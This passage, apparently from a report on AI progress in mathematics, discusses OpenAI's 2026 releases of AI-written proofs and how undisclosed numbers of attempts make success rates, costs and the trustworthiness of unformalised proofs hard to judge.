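By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 mathematical papers that month. The count includes every solution by anyone, regardless of cost, so it isn't a benchmark score, but it shows how quickly the September results became dated. Future models may also have seen some of the proofs in training.

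OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs in that release and planned to add more, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

### Proofs with an unknown number of attempts

A proof Lean has accepted is certain however many attempts it took, but it doesn't show how often attempts succeed, and announcements often leave out the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results" and estimates that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success.

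An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compares reporting only the cost of successful attempts to a lottery winner mentioning only the price of the winning ticket. The proofs are just as valuable, but their real cost includes the failed attempts. In FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's two successful attempts cost $465 in total, while the whole run cost about $20,000.

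Failures are common even on easier problems. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1% to 2% of attempts had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems.

OpenAI disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems for its October release, and the published papers fall into 372 groups of related results. The ratio of groups to problems is 9.3%, but this isn't a reliable success rate. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems too.

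Coverage also depends on the number of attempts per problem. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but it could still have run the same prompt several times. If OpenAI had run each problem ten times and kept any success, a coverage of 9.3% would be compatible with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 0.93% to 9.3%. OpenAI says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but that average excludes problems that produced no result.

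Public leaderboards can also leave out how many attempts each solution took. On Lean's formalization leaderboard, outside participants submit their own solutions, and each solution counts once regardless of the number of attempts. In September 2026, a system called Axiom Prover was in first place with 264 problems solved.

Undisclosed attempts can also affect whether readers should believe a proof written in ordinary language. If a company generates a thousand arguments and publishes the most convincing one, it may have selected an error that is unusually hard to spot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 results came with code that a computer could check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a later figure of about 42% of the main results. It also reports that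 OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, a mistake that Lean's kernel would have rejected.
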